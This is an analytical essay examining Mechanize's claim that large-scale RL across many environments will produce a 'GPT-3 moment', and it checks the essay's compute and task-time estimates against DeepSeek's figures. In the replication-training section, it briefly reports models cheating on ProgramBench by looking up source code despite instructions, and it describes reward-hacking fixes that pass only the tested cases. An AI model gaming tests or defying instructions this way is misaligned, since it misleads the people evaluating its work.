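# Mechanize's essay "The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL"

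## What does the essay claim, and how far does the comparison with GPT-3 hold?

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of the San Francisco start-up Mechanize, published the short essay *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* on 20 June 2025. It is about reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. They thought RL on language models was at the stage language modelling had reached just before OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020. They expected a similar jump in generality, with a model picking up entirely new tasks quickly after RL in thousands of different settings. They saw a shortage of such settings as the obstacle.

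### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples or tasks, such as several thousand film reviews that people have labelled "positive" or "negative".

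RL requires tasks and a way of scoring the model's attempts, but not correct answers for the model to copy. An RL environment supplies the tasks and the scoring, along with a simulated setting in which the model acts and the tools it can use. In a coding task, for example, the model might receive the code of a small hotel-booking program, a command line, and an instruction to fix a bug that adds an extra night to the bill when a stay crosses the end of a month. The model reads some files, edits a few lines, runs the program and stops. A script then runs twenty tests that the model has not seen and returns a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 if any fails.

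One complete attempt of this kind is called a rollout. In a common form of RL, the model makes several rollouts of the same task and the algorithm compares them. Suppose the number of rollouts, called the group size, is eight, and two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. In the simplest version, the algorithm makes the tokens of the successful rollouts more probable and those of the failures less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. A task is therefore useful only while it is neither too hard nor too easy for the model, and a model that improves needs a supply of harder tasks. Developers can also reuse a task in later rounds; one pass through the whole set of tasks is called an epoch.

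### The authors and their interest

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil came to Mechanize from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI and that Besiroglu had co-founded, according to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle. When they announced the company in April 2025, they said its purpose was to fully automate the economy, and that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025).

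Mechanize sells RL environments to AI labs, so it benefits if they believe that environments are the scarce input for the next big advance. The essay ends with a notice that the company is hiring engineers to build them. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the essay's unsupported claims most closely, though not a reason to think its thesis is false.

In August 2026 Google was in talks to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff for about $1.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). A month later the deal was complete and Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had moved to Google DeepMind, according to a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Google's motive, according to the same account, was its weakness in coding.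 The deal is good evidence that a leading laboratory wanted people with these skills, but weak evidence for the essay's larger forecast, because better coding is worth paying for even if the improvement doesn't carry over to other tasks.

### The argument in five steps

The essay's reasoning comes down to five claims:

1. Before GPT-3, a developer who wanted the best results on a task had to pretrain a model on general text and then fine-tune it for that task.
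2. Scaling up changed this. One model could now do many tasks "few-shot", that is, from a few examples in the prompt and with no further training. It was also task-agnostic, meaning that nobody had built or trained it for any one of those tasks.
3. RL in 2025 resembles the older state of affairs. Laboratories fine-tune models on narrow tasks in specialised environments, and the results are brittle: performance drops quickly outside the situations that the model met in training.
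4. RL on a massive scale, across thousands of diverse environments, will produce models with strong few-shot, task-agnostic abilities.
5. The missing input is environments, in numbers and variety far beyond anything that existed in 2025.

The two claims about GPT-3 are historical, so readers can check them against the record. The description of RL in 2025 as narrow and brittle is also a factual claim, but Barnett and colleagues give evidence only for the narrowness. They cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose RL stage they say used roughly 600,000 maths problems. They describe no experiment that shows brittleness and give no example of a model that failed when its surroundings changed.

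The claim that broad RL will generalise is a forecast, supported almost entirely by the analogy with GPT-3. The shortage of environments is partly a fact about 2025 and partly a projection. Mechanize estimates that an RL run on the scale of frontier pretraining would need tasks that would take people about 10,000 years to do, and it proposes to get most of them by having models copy existing software. The shortage and this proposal matter much less if broad RL does not generalise.

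### What GPT-3 did

The essay describes the years before 2020 accurately. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wrote that strong performance on a language task typically required fine-tuning on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. They objected to the burden of collecting a new dataset each time. They also worried that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples can learn accidental regularities in them and then do badly on anything else. Barnett and colleagues made much the same complaint about RL five years later.

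An existing alternative was to put an instruction or a few examples into the prompt and let the model continue the text, but it worked badly. With this method GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, scored 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and trailed the best system by more than 35 points on a test of answering questions in conversation. Brown and colleagues kept the approach and scaled it up. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. For the few-shot tests, they put as many solved examples into the prompt as would fit, usually between 10 and 100, and did not change the weights.

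The results ranged from better than any fine-tuned rival to no better than guessing. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | What the model must do | Few-shot GPT-3 | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| PIQA | Judge how everyday objects behave | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language tasks, averaged | 71.8 | 89.0 |
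| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE-h | Pass high-school reading exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| WiC | Tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 |

GPT-3's win on TriviaQA is more impressive than its win on PIQA, because the fine-tuned system it beat could search 21 million documents and GPT-3 could not. Brown and colleagues warn that some of the PIQA test may have leaked into the training text. Guessing would score 50% on WiC.

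Barnett and colleagues write that GPT-3 was "often outperforming carefully fine-tuned models". Brown and colleagues wrote more cautiously that few-shot GPT-3 was sometimes competitive with the best fine-tuned models and occasionally better, and the scores support their wording. "Often" is defensible only for comparisons with weaker models such as BERT-Large, an older and far smaller model that averaged 69.0 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning. GPT-3 beat it on four of the eight tasks. On COPA, the highest score came from a fine-tuned model with 11 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3 has. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3 itself, so their paper does not compare few-shot prompting with fine-tuning at equal model size.

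The analogy can still hold after this correction, because it depends on improvement with scale, for which the evidence is strong. The same prompting method that had earlier scored 4% on Natural Questions scored 29.9% with GPT-3. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and found that the benefit of examples in the prompt tended to grow with model size. On most tests the gains were smooth. Arithmetic was an exception, with a sharp jump between the second-largest model and the largest, which could reliably add and subtract two-digit numbers. The word "moment" is slightly misleading, because GPT-3 mostly continued an existing trend.

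Barnett and colleagues do not explain why broad training should produce an ability to adapt, but Brown and colleagues offer an explanation for text. A document sometimes contains many instances of the same small task, such as a list of words with their translations. To predict the later items well, a model has to pick up the pattern from the earlier ones, so pretraining includes practice in adapting. They describe this as meta-learning, with a slow outer loop (training, which builds up skills) and a fast inner loop (the prompt, where the model applies those skills to the task). The essay's forecast depends on something similar being true of RL, where a model that has had to find its way around thousands of unfamiliar environments would get better at handling unfamiliar environments in general.

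The comparison also relies on more than the 2020 paper established. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks that were already in its training text. GPT-3 did show some skill at tasks they designed to be unlikely to appear in that text, such as unscrambling words. But Barnett and colleagues expect RL to produce models capable of "quickly adapting to entirely new tasks", which is more than anyone had proved for GPT-3.

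Fine-tuning came back after GPT-3, because the raw model continued a text and did not reliably do what the user asked. In 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on human-written examples of good responses and then improved by RL on people's judgements of its answers. ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, followed later that year, and some form of instruction training has been standard ever since. The older fine-tuning needed a separate dataset and training run for each task, whereas a developer does instruction training once for requests of every kind, and this difference helps the essay's argument.

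### Where the comparison strains

GPT-3 made separate fine-tuning for each task dispensable. If one RL run across thousands of environments did the same for the separate, laborious training of each narrow skill, the parallel would be close. One objection is that the essay's title oversells broad RL because it adds a step to training, whereas GPT-3 removed one. RL at any scale still needs pretraining, since a model that cannot yet write code will never produce a successful rollout to learn from. Barnett and colleagues agree that pretraining had to come first. They do not address the objection to the title, but the parallel with fine-tuning is a good answer to it.

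Laboratories' work since then fits the view of RL as a powerful addition to pretraining. Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that the laboratories were concentrating on more computing power for RL while pretraining went on improving, and they credited RL with major gains in capability. But the objection still leaves a difficulty. GPT-3's few-shot skill stood out because earlier models had so little of it. RL in 2025 started from models that could already do many things from a prompt, so when such a model handles an unfamiliar task after RL, its pretraining may be the reason.

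Another complaint is that the essay came late, because DeepSeek-R1 had already been the GPT-3 moment for RL. R1's release in January 2025 startled the industry, and technology shares lost roughly a trillion dollars. The essay mentions R1 only as an example of how small RL datasets were, but a reply follows from its definition of the moment, which is based on ability, especially on new tasks. Training on maths problems was not designed to produce that ability. If the test were public attention, GPT-3 itself would do poorly, since most people first noticed language models two and a half years later, with ChatGPT. GPT-2 may be the better counterpart for R1 (a comparison the essay does not draw), because both showed that a method worked before anyone had tried it at scale on varied material. R1 did show that automatically scored tasks can produce large gains, so that part of the essay's case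 was already established when the essay appeared.

The analogy with GPT-3 is weakest on training data. GPT-3 was trained on text that people had already written for their own reasons. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web pages down to 570 gigabytes, then added books and other collections. No comparable supply of RL environments existed in 2025. Somebody has to get the booking program running, describe the fault, and write tests that catch wrong repairs without rejecting right ones, then repeat the process for the next task.

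Barnett and colleagues respond that software is as abundant online as text, and that an existing program supplies its own standard of correctness, because a copy is correct if it behaves like the original. They admit that good tests still take a lot of engineering. They could also have argued that language models can draft specifications and tests, so each environment should take less labour as models improve.

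Environments that are cheap to build might still be too similar. Web text covers tax law, football and bereavement because people write about everything, so OpenAI got variety along with volume. Environments are only as varied as their builders make them, and builders tend to choose tasks that a script can score. The founders' own plans show this tendency. In April 2025, Barnett and colleagues wanted to simulate jobs in full, including long tasks with no clear criteria for success and work that people have to coordinate with each other. In their June essay, they call for tasks that a computer can score automatically, and they find these in software. A model could train in thousands of such environments and still encounter only a small part of what people do at work.

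Feedback is also scarcer in RL than in pretraining, and less reliable. Each of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens gave the algorithm a prediction to correct, while a rollout in the booking example may run to thousands of tokens and return a single 0 or 1. With several rollouts per task, even a small collection of tasks can use a lot of computing. The feedback is less reliable because a fix to the booking program that works only for the months in the test script earns the same reward as a proper one, and training will reinforce both equally. Pretraining has no close equivalent of this problem, since the only way to score better is to predict the text better.

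## How much training does the essay say is needed, and do its numbers hold?

Barnett and colleagues measure their estimate of 10,000 years in model-facing task-time, the time people would need to do each distinct training task once. They got two of the inputs wrong, one by a factor of about three or more and the other by about five or more, but the errors partly cancel. The same method with DeepSeek's own figures gives about 4,000 to 120,000 years.

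### From six years to 10,000

Barnett and colleagues start from the 600,000 maths problems they attribute to DeepSeek-R1. At five minutes per problem, a person would need 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years without a break, which they round to six. They put the compute of R1's RL stage at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They take 1,000 times that amount, 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as comparable to a frontier pretraining budget. They therefore multiply the six years by 1,000 and round the resulting 6,000 up to 10,000, since they only want the right order of magnitude.

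Multiplying the years and the compute by the same factor works only under certain conditions. The compute of an RL run is roughly:

**compute = tasks × epochs × group size × tokens per rollout × FLOP per token**

Task-time is the number of tasks multiplied by the minutes a person needs for each. It therefore grows in proportion to compute only if four things stay the same: the number of epochs, the group size, the FLOP per token, and the number of tokens the model generates per minute of human work. Barnett and colleagues state their assumption about epochs and group size, and admit that they have little data on it, but they don't mention the other two.

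FLOP per token depends mainly on model size. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token. A model that used ten times as many would need about ten times the compute per token, and would use 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP after only 600 years of tasks.

The number of tokens a model generates per minute of human work can change the answer just as much once tasks get longer. If R1's rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens and each problem would take a person five minutes, the rate was 800 tokens per minute. If the tasks were instead small programs that would each take a person 40 hours to write, and the model wrote each one in 480,000 tokens, the rate would be only 200, so the same compute would require 24,000 years of tasks instead of 6,000. If false starts and debugging brought the total to 4.8 million tokens per program, the rate would be 2,000 and the same compute would require 2,400 years.

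Longer tasks also reduce the number of tasks developers have to make. The essay's estimate implies 600 million five-minute problems. In the 40-hour example, a developer would need about 5 million programs at the lower token rate and about 500,000 at the higher one.

### What DeepSeek reported

The figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP comes from an estimate that Erdil published in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Erdil inferred about 8,000 training steps and an average rollout of about 4,000 tokens from DeepSeek's graphs. DeepSeek had not said how many questions it used per step or how many rollouts it generated per question, so Erdil used the numbers from its earlier work, which were 1,024 questions and 64 rollouts of each. This gives 524 million rollouts and about 2 trillion tokens. Each token takes about 8 FLOP per active weight, half for generating it and half for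 learning from it, which brings the total to about 6 × 10²³. Erdil called the two borrowed numbers the biggest source of uncertainty. The Mechanize essay repeats the result without this warning.

With only 600,000 problems, 524 million rollouts would mean about 870 attempts at each problem, spread over nearly 14 epochs. A revised version of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that used RL alone, was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. That makes 5.3 million rollouts, about a hundredth of Erdil's figure. At 4,000 to 8,000 tokens each, they would have taken roughly 10²² FLOP.

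GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) provide a separate check on Erdil's estimate for R1-Zero. The run took 101,000 of them on Nvidia's H800 chips, according to DeepSeek's supplement to its 2025 Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. At the peak speed Erdil assumed for the H800, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the chips could have delivered at most 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than his estimate. DeepSeek's pretraining reached about 23% of peak speed, and at that efficiency R1-Zero would have used about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. RL tends to be less efficient, because a chip that generates long answers one token at a time is idle for much of the time, so the true figure probably lies between 10²² and 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

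The figure of 600,000 problems is a plainer mistake, because these are worked solutions used for fine-tuning, not RL problems. An intermediate version of R1 generated the solutions, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. About 395,000 are for maths questions and most of the rest are for code. DeepSeek sampled several solutions per question, so there may be far fewer questions than solutions. Erdil had described this dataset correctly in January.

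For RL, DeepSeek's supplement lists 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 competitive programming problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. A program can check the answers to these 88,000 tasks. Another 78,000 prompts concern helpfulness and harmlessness, and other models score the responses. DeepSeek's figures are not quite consistent, since 10,400 steps of 32 questions over the reported 1.6 epochs would require 208,000 distinct questions. Even 208,000 is only about a third of 600,000.

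Here is the essay's calculation again with both sets of figures:

| | Barnett and colleagues | From DeepSeek's rollouts | From DeepSeek's GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute, in FLOP | 6 × 10²³ | about 10²² | about 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Increase needed to reach 6 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 times | 60,000 times | 5,000 times |
| Distinct tasks | 600,000 | 88,000–208,000 | 88,000–208,000 |
| Task-time at five minutes each | 6 years | 0.8–2 years | 0.8–2 years |
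| Task-time needed for 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6,000 years | 50,000–120,000 years | 4,000–10,000 years |

The essay's estimate of 10,000 years falls within the corrected range, but partly by luck, because two of its errors push in opposite directions. It overestimates the number of tasks, which raises the estimate, and the compute per run, which lowers it.

The figure of five minutes per problem also looks doubtful. Barnett and colleagues give no source for it, and R1's maths questions go up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. An average of 15 minutes would triple every figure in the last row. A bigger model would lower them. With this much uncertainty, "likely" is too strong for the claim that 10,000 years is the correct order of magnitude.

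### Continuous years and working years

The six years are continuous, because they come from dividing 50,000 hours by the 8,760 hours in a year. Estimates for software projects normally count working years of about 2,000 hours. Barnett and colleagues compare their 10,000 years with Windows Server 2008, the game GTA V and Red Hat Linux 7.1, each of which they put on the order of 10,000 years of human effort. But 10,000 continuous years is 87.6 million hours, or about 44,000 working years, so the training tasks would amount to more than four such projects. That discrepancy is tolerable in a rough comparison, but it makes a fourfold difference to the wage bill for anyone planning to pay people to do or check the tasks.

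The essay's comparison with GPT-3 holds. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens correspond to about 225 billion words, at the usual three-quarters of a word per token. Working without a break, a person would take about 10,700 years to type them at 40 words a minute, or about 25,700 years to compose them at 1,000 words an hour. Barnett and colleagues' estimate of "tens of thousands of years" is fair, and it counts years of continuous work, as their figure for R1 does. The corrected count of questions puts R1's dataset at two years of work or less, which makes it even smaller compared with GPT-3's.

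### Would RL on this scale be good value?

Barnett and colleagues call the expansion "economically efficient". They argue that compute dominates the cost of training, so RL could grow to the size of pretraining and improve performance significantly without adding much to overall costs. This reasoning doesn't work as it stands, because growing RL from almost nothing to match pretraining would roughly double compute, and with it the cost of training. Overall costs would stay about level only if a laboratory moved compute from pretraining to RL, or if training were a small part of its spending.

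Tasks also have to be cheap. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $5.3 million by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $1.1 billion. This comes to less than $2 of compute per task for 600 million five-minute problems, or about $200 per task for 5 million 40-hour programs. Compute remains the main expense only if a task costs less than this to make, and the price of an RL task varies widely with how people produce it.

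R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American contest for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during an RL training run that cost about $202,000. In early 2025 Epoch AI expected much better results once laboratories increased their RL budgets by a few more orders of magnitude. But the published curves are roughly logarithmic, as Epoch AI noted in a later essay, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. A thousandfold increase consists of three such steps, and the last uses 90% of the compute for a third of the gain.

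Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a more pessimistic argument in October 2025. OpenAI had published charts of its reasoning model o1 that plot AIME scores against the compute used for RL training and for inference (running the finished model), both on logarithmic scales. Ord observed that the training line rises only about half as steeply as the inference line, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. To match the gain from letting the model think 100 times longer, RL needs 100², or 10,000, times more compute. Epoch AI's earlier reading of another OpenAI chart is consistent with this. It found that a version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of the RL compute of its successor, o3, scored about 25%. By Ord's ratio, the essay's thousandfold increase in RL would raise scores as much as letting the model think about 32 times longer.

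One good reply to Ord's comparison is that a developer pays for training once but for inference every time somebody uses the model. If customers already use $1 billion of inference a year, thinking 32 times longer adds $31 billion a year, whereas the RL run costs about $1.1 billion once. Another good reply is that longer thinking depends on RL. Epoch AI pointed out that models with only modest training after pretraining, such as the original GPT-4, gain little from more time to think. Some of the gains that Ord attributes to inference therefore come from RL.

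Another reply, which is correct, is that AIME scores cannot measure skill at unfamiliar tasks, which is what Barnett and colleagues expect from broad RL. This doesn't support the essay, though it removes evidence against it. Ord's argument is still a serious problem for the claim of efficiency. A 10,000-fold increase is affordable when it starts from a few dollars' worth of compute, as it did for the first steps of R1-Zero. It is harder to afford once RL already costs as much as pretraining, the scale the essay recommends.

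### RL compute since 2025

Few companies disclose how much compute they use for RL, but in 2025 some gave enough detail for Epoch AI to estimate it. Its estimates were less than 10²⁰ FLOP for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and about 10²³ for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which is under 1% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Both models were first trained on solutions from other reasoning models, so they are poor guides to how much RL compute a frontier model needs.

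OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, a figure that almost certainly covers only the RL stage, and released o3 four months after o1. Epoch AI calculated that if RL compute grew tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs, then above 10²⁶ FLOP in total, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI also warned that a shortage of suitable problems could stop the growth earlier, which is also the main concern in the essay. In July 2025, less than three weeks after the essay appeared, xAI announced that it had run RL for Grok 4 at pretraining scale.

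The best recent information comes from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before RL begins and so leaves out whatever RL adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. This total includes RL, according to a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

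RL for most of these models therefore used less than a sixth of the 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the essay's estimate. At the essay's rate of six years of task-time per 6 × 10²³ FLOP, that is under 1,000 years. Anthropic has not said how it divided the compute between pretraining and RL, so the real amount could be far smaller. The strongest Claude models may have used more, since "most" allows for exceptions, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN.

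However, some of the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP did advance the frontier. McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms as well as more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, the same amount of compute does not always produce the same gain in ability, and both the essay's target and Ord's ratio are less informative than they look. But better algorithms do not necessarily reduce the need for varied tasks, because a method that learns more from each rollout could use up a set of tasks sooner.

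Anthropic's accounts also support the essay's claim about costs better than the essay's own argument does. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). At DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP, a run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about a ninth of that. However, a laboratory may first need many trial runs to find out which tasks and scoring methods work, and Epoch AI cautioned that this research could cost far more than the final run.

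## What is replication training, and can it supply enough tasks?

In replication training, a model learns by RL to reproduce an existing program's behaviour from a detailed specification of what it does. Barnett and colleagues expected this method to supply most of the 10,000 years of task-time. By mid-2026, models could copy a 16,000-line program almost perfectly, and AI agents could do much of the work of turning programs into tasks. There is much less evidence that the leading laboratories train on such tasks.

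### One task from start to finish

Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with simple command-line tools, such as those for encryption. Suppose the original tool scrambles a file with a password and can restore it later. A builder gets the tool running and writes the specification, explaining how the tool turns a password into a key, splits a file into 16-byte blocks, and fills up the last block, and what message appears when the password is wrong.

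The model receives the specification, an empty folder and a command line, but not the original source code. It writes its own version, tests it on a few files and fixes what fails. When the model stops, a script runs the original and the copy on the same hidden set of files and passwords, then compares the outputs byte by byte. In the strictest version, the reward is 1 if every output matches and 0 otherwise. The rest of the training step is the same as with the booking program.

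Even this comparison needs some preparation, because good encryption tools mix a random number into each file. The original produces a different output every time, so a perfect copy would fail the test. The builder has to give both programs the same random number or check that each can decrypt the other's files.

According to Barnett and colleagues, a long task of this kind, such as a 10,000-line encryption tool, would train five skills that models often lacked in 2025. The model must understand detailed instructions, carry them out without errors, notice and fix its earlier mistakes, maintain quality through work that would take a person a month, and keep going when a solution only looks good enough. Encryption demands precision because one wrong step usually changes the whole output, so a failed test gives little information about where the mistake is.

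Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests are difficult to write and that programmers seldom copy software exactly, with exceptions such as moving a program to another platform or replacing an old system. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) turns this kind of work into tasks. An agent receives a program's complete source code and has to produce an equivalent in another language, and hidden tests check the result through the program's normal interface. Barnett and colleagues also do not expect replication training to lead to the full automation of labour. A model that can build complex software from a precise design may still be poor at management, or at planning outside software.

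### Specifications and tests

Somebody has to work out a program's specification from the program itself, and critics of the essay saw this as a serious weakness in its comparison with pretraining. A specification that covered every unusual case could be almost as long as the code. Language models can draft the specification from the source code, and other models can check it, but errors may remain.

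A better solution is to let the model run the original. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) does this with 200 open-source programs, from small utilities to the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The model gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. If the documentation doesn't explain what the program does with an empty file, the model can try one. The task therefore also requires skill at investigation. Four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions probing the original, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*.

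Yang and colleagues also automated much of the construction. An agent compiled each program, wrote tests by running it on varied inputs, and removed the source code from what the model would see. The 200 programs have nearly 249,000 tests, with a median of 770 per program. Yang and colleagues note that the same process can produce training data.

Tests cannot prove that two programs behave identically, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. Suppose the encryption tool adds a full extra block when a file's length is an exact multiple of 16 bytes, and the model overlooks this. About one file in 16 exposes the fault. If the builder tests 20 files of random length, the faulty copy has more than a one in four chance of passing every test. With 100 files, the chance falls below 0.2%. But a fault that affects one input in 10,000 would go undetected in 770 random tests about 93% of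 the time.

Builders can choose test inputs more effectively than at random. In ProgramBench, the agent that writes the tests looks for lines of the original program's code that no test has yet run. Its tests for jq, a tool for processing data, ran 82% of the lines, about the same as the developers' own tests. Its tests for the PHP interpreter ran 62%, compared with 65% for the developers' tests. These results are respectable for ordinary software, but running a line once doesn't check it for every input.

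Deciding how to reward an incomplete copy is harder. If the reward is all or nothing and no rollout produces a perfect copy, the model learns nothing. Vetto recommends basing the reward on the share of tests passed, so the model can learn long before it succeeds. But Yang and colleagues warn that this share does not reliably correspond to how much of the program works. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *NL2Repo-Pro*, a benchmark of 150 large software libraries, that it can overstate how much works. The clear-cut grading that Barnett and colleagues promised is therefore easiest to use on programs the model can already copy at least occasionally.

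Models also sometimes cheat when they can. Yang and colleagues repeated their test with internet access and told the models not to cheat. A panel of AI judges flagged the three stronger models on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so Yang and colleagues concluded that blocking the internet was safer than trying to detect cheating.

Vetto, which sells such tasks and so has a reason to stress their difficulty, found duplicate tests and other defects in ProgramBench. For Vetto's own set of 50 tasks, five models write tests for each program in up to 15 separate attempts. Other agents then find and repair faults, and people decide the doubtful cases. Starting from an existing program evidently saves a task builder a great deal of work, but the tests still have to be written and checked.

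### Code the model may have seen

Most programs that are easy to turn into tasks are open source, so their code was probably in the model's pretraining text. A model that wrote such a program from memory would pass the tests without using most of the five skills, and RL would reinforce recalling code.

Yang and colleagues tested whether models relied on memory by making them write each program in a different language from the original. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored noticeably lower, as one would expect if they did. All three OpenAI models improved by about 4%, and the rest barely changed. The requirement led many models to use Python, which may suit them better, so the test doesn't separate memory from skill very well.

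Better evidence comes from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the evaluation organisation METR. Its developers screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models succeeded on several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the results, although Epoch AI does not rule out that it helped.

Private code avoids the problem, but it is scarcer. Kourabi and Patel believe demand for coding environments is high enough for companies to buy failed start-ups just for their unpublished code. If laboratories need programs that models haven't seen, the abundance of software on the internet helps less than Barnett and colleagues suggest.

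### Work without an original to match

Most work outside software has no original that a script could check it against. Two good marketing plans may share hardly a sentence, and even two correct tax memos can differ in wording and order.

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, extended replication training to science by no longer requiring an exact match. For each task, they removed a results figure from a published paper and gave an agent an hour and a seventh of a powerful chip to reproduce the figure by running the experiment. They made 310 tasks from 100 papers and used 242 for RL and 68 for testing. The trained model, Faraday, has 27 billion weights and delegates programming to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5.

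The agent often has to shrink the experiment to finish within the hour, so a faithful attempt may not produce an identical figure. Another AI agent therefore judges each attempt against a list of criteria, such as whether the experiment tests the paper's claim and whether the agent cheated. To check these grades against human judgement, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 people with research training. The AI judge scored Faraday above both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of the test tasks.

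This is an actual case of RL on replication tasks, and the tasks took people little work to make, since a model found and removed the figures and people only inspected the results. But Falck and colleagues had to replace an objective comparison with the judgement of a judge built on GPT-5.5, the model that Faraday also used for programming. The approach is promising for research that runs on a computer, but we can learn little from it about a nurse's or a manager's work.

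### What models can now copy

MirrorCode contains 25 programs from fields such as cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. A model can run the original program, read its documentation and check its work against some of the tests. Epoch AI explains that 34% of the tests, on average, stay hidden so that a model cannot pass by storing a table of expected answers. A copy counts as a success only if it gives exactly the right output on every test.

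Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an obscure command for editing dates, so the task is not strictly solved. Opus 4.7 scored highest on the benchmark, at 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The benchmark's developers estimated that the best models a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July. Stronger models have come out since.

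The same model, Opus 4.7, looked far worse on ProgramBench in May 2026. It did not fully reproduce any of the 200 programs, and it passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of them. Less than a week after the paper's date, GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve one of the tasks (Lieret, 2026, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*).

Much of the gap between the benchmarks probably comes from how much help and time models get. ProgramBench hides all its tests and stops a run after six hours, and Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program. MirrorCode allows far more work, and one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

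Hobbyists are using AI in a similar way to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the published programs, 404 Media reported in October 2026. This used to take volunteers years. The task differs from replication from a specification because hobbyists can study the game's machine code, which both benchmarks forbid. But they can still check their result against the original game.

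### What should a task cost?

Two months after the June essay, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that laboratories should buy fewer and better tasks. They calculated how much compute a single task uses in one training run:

**500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480**

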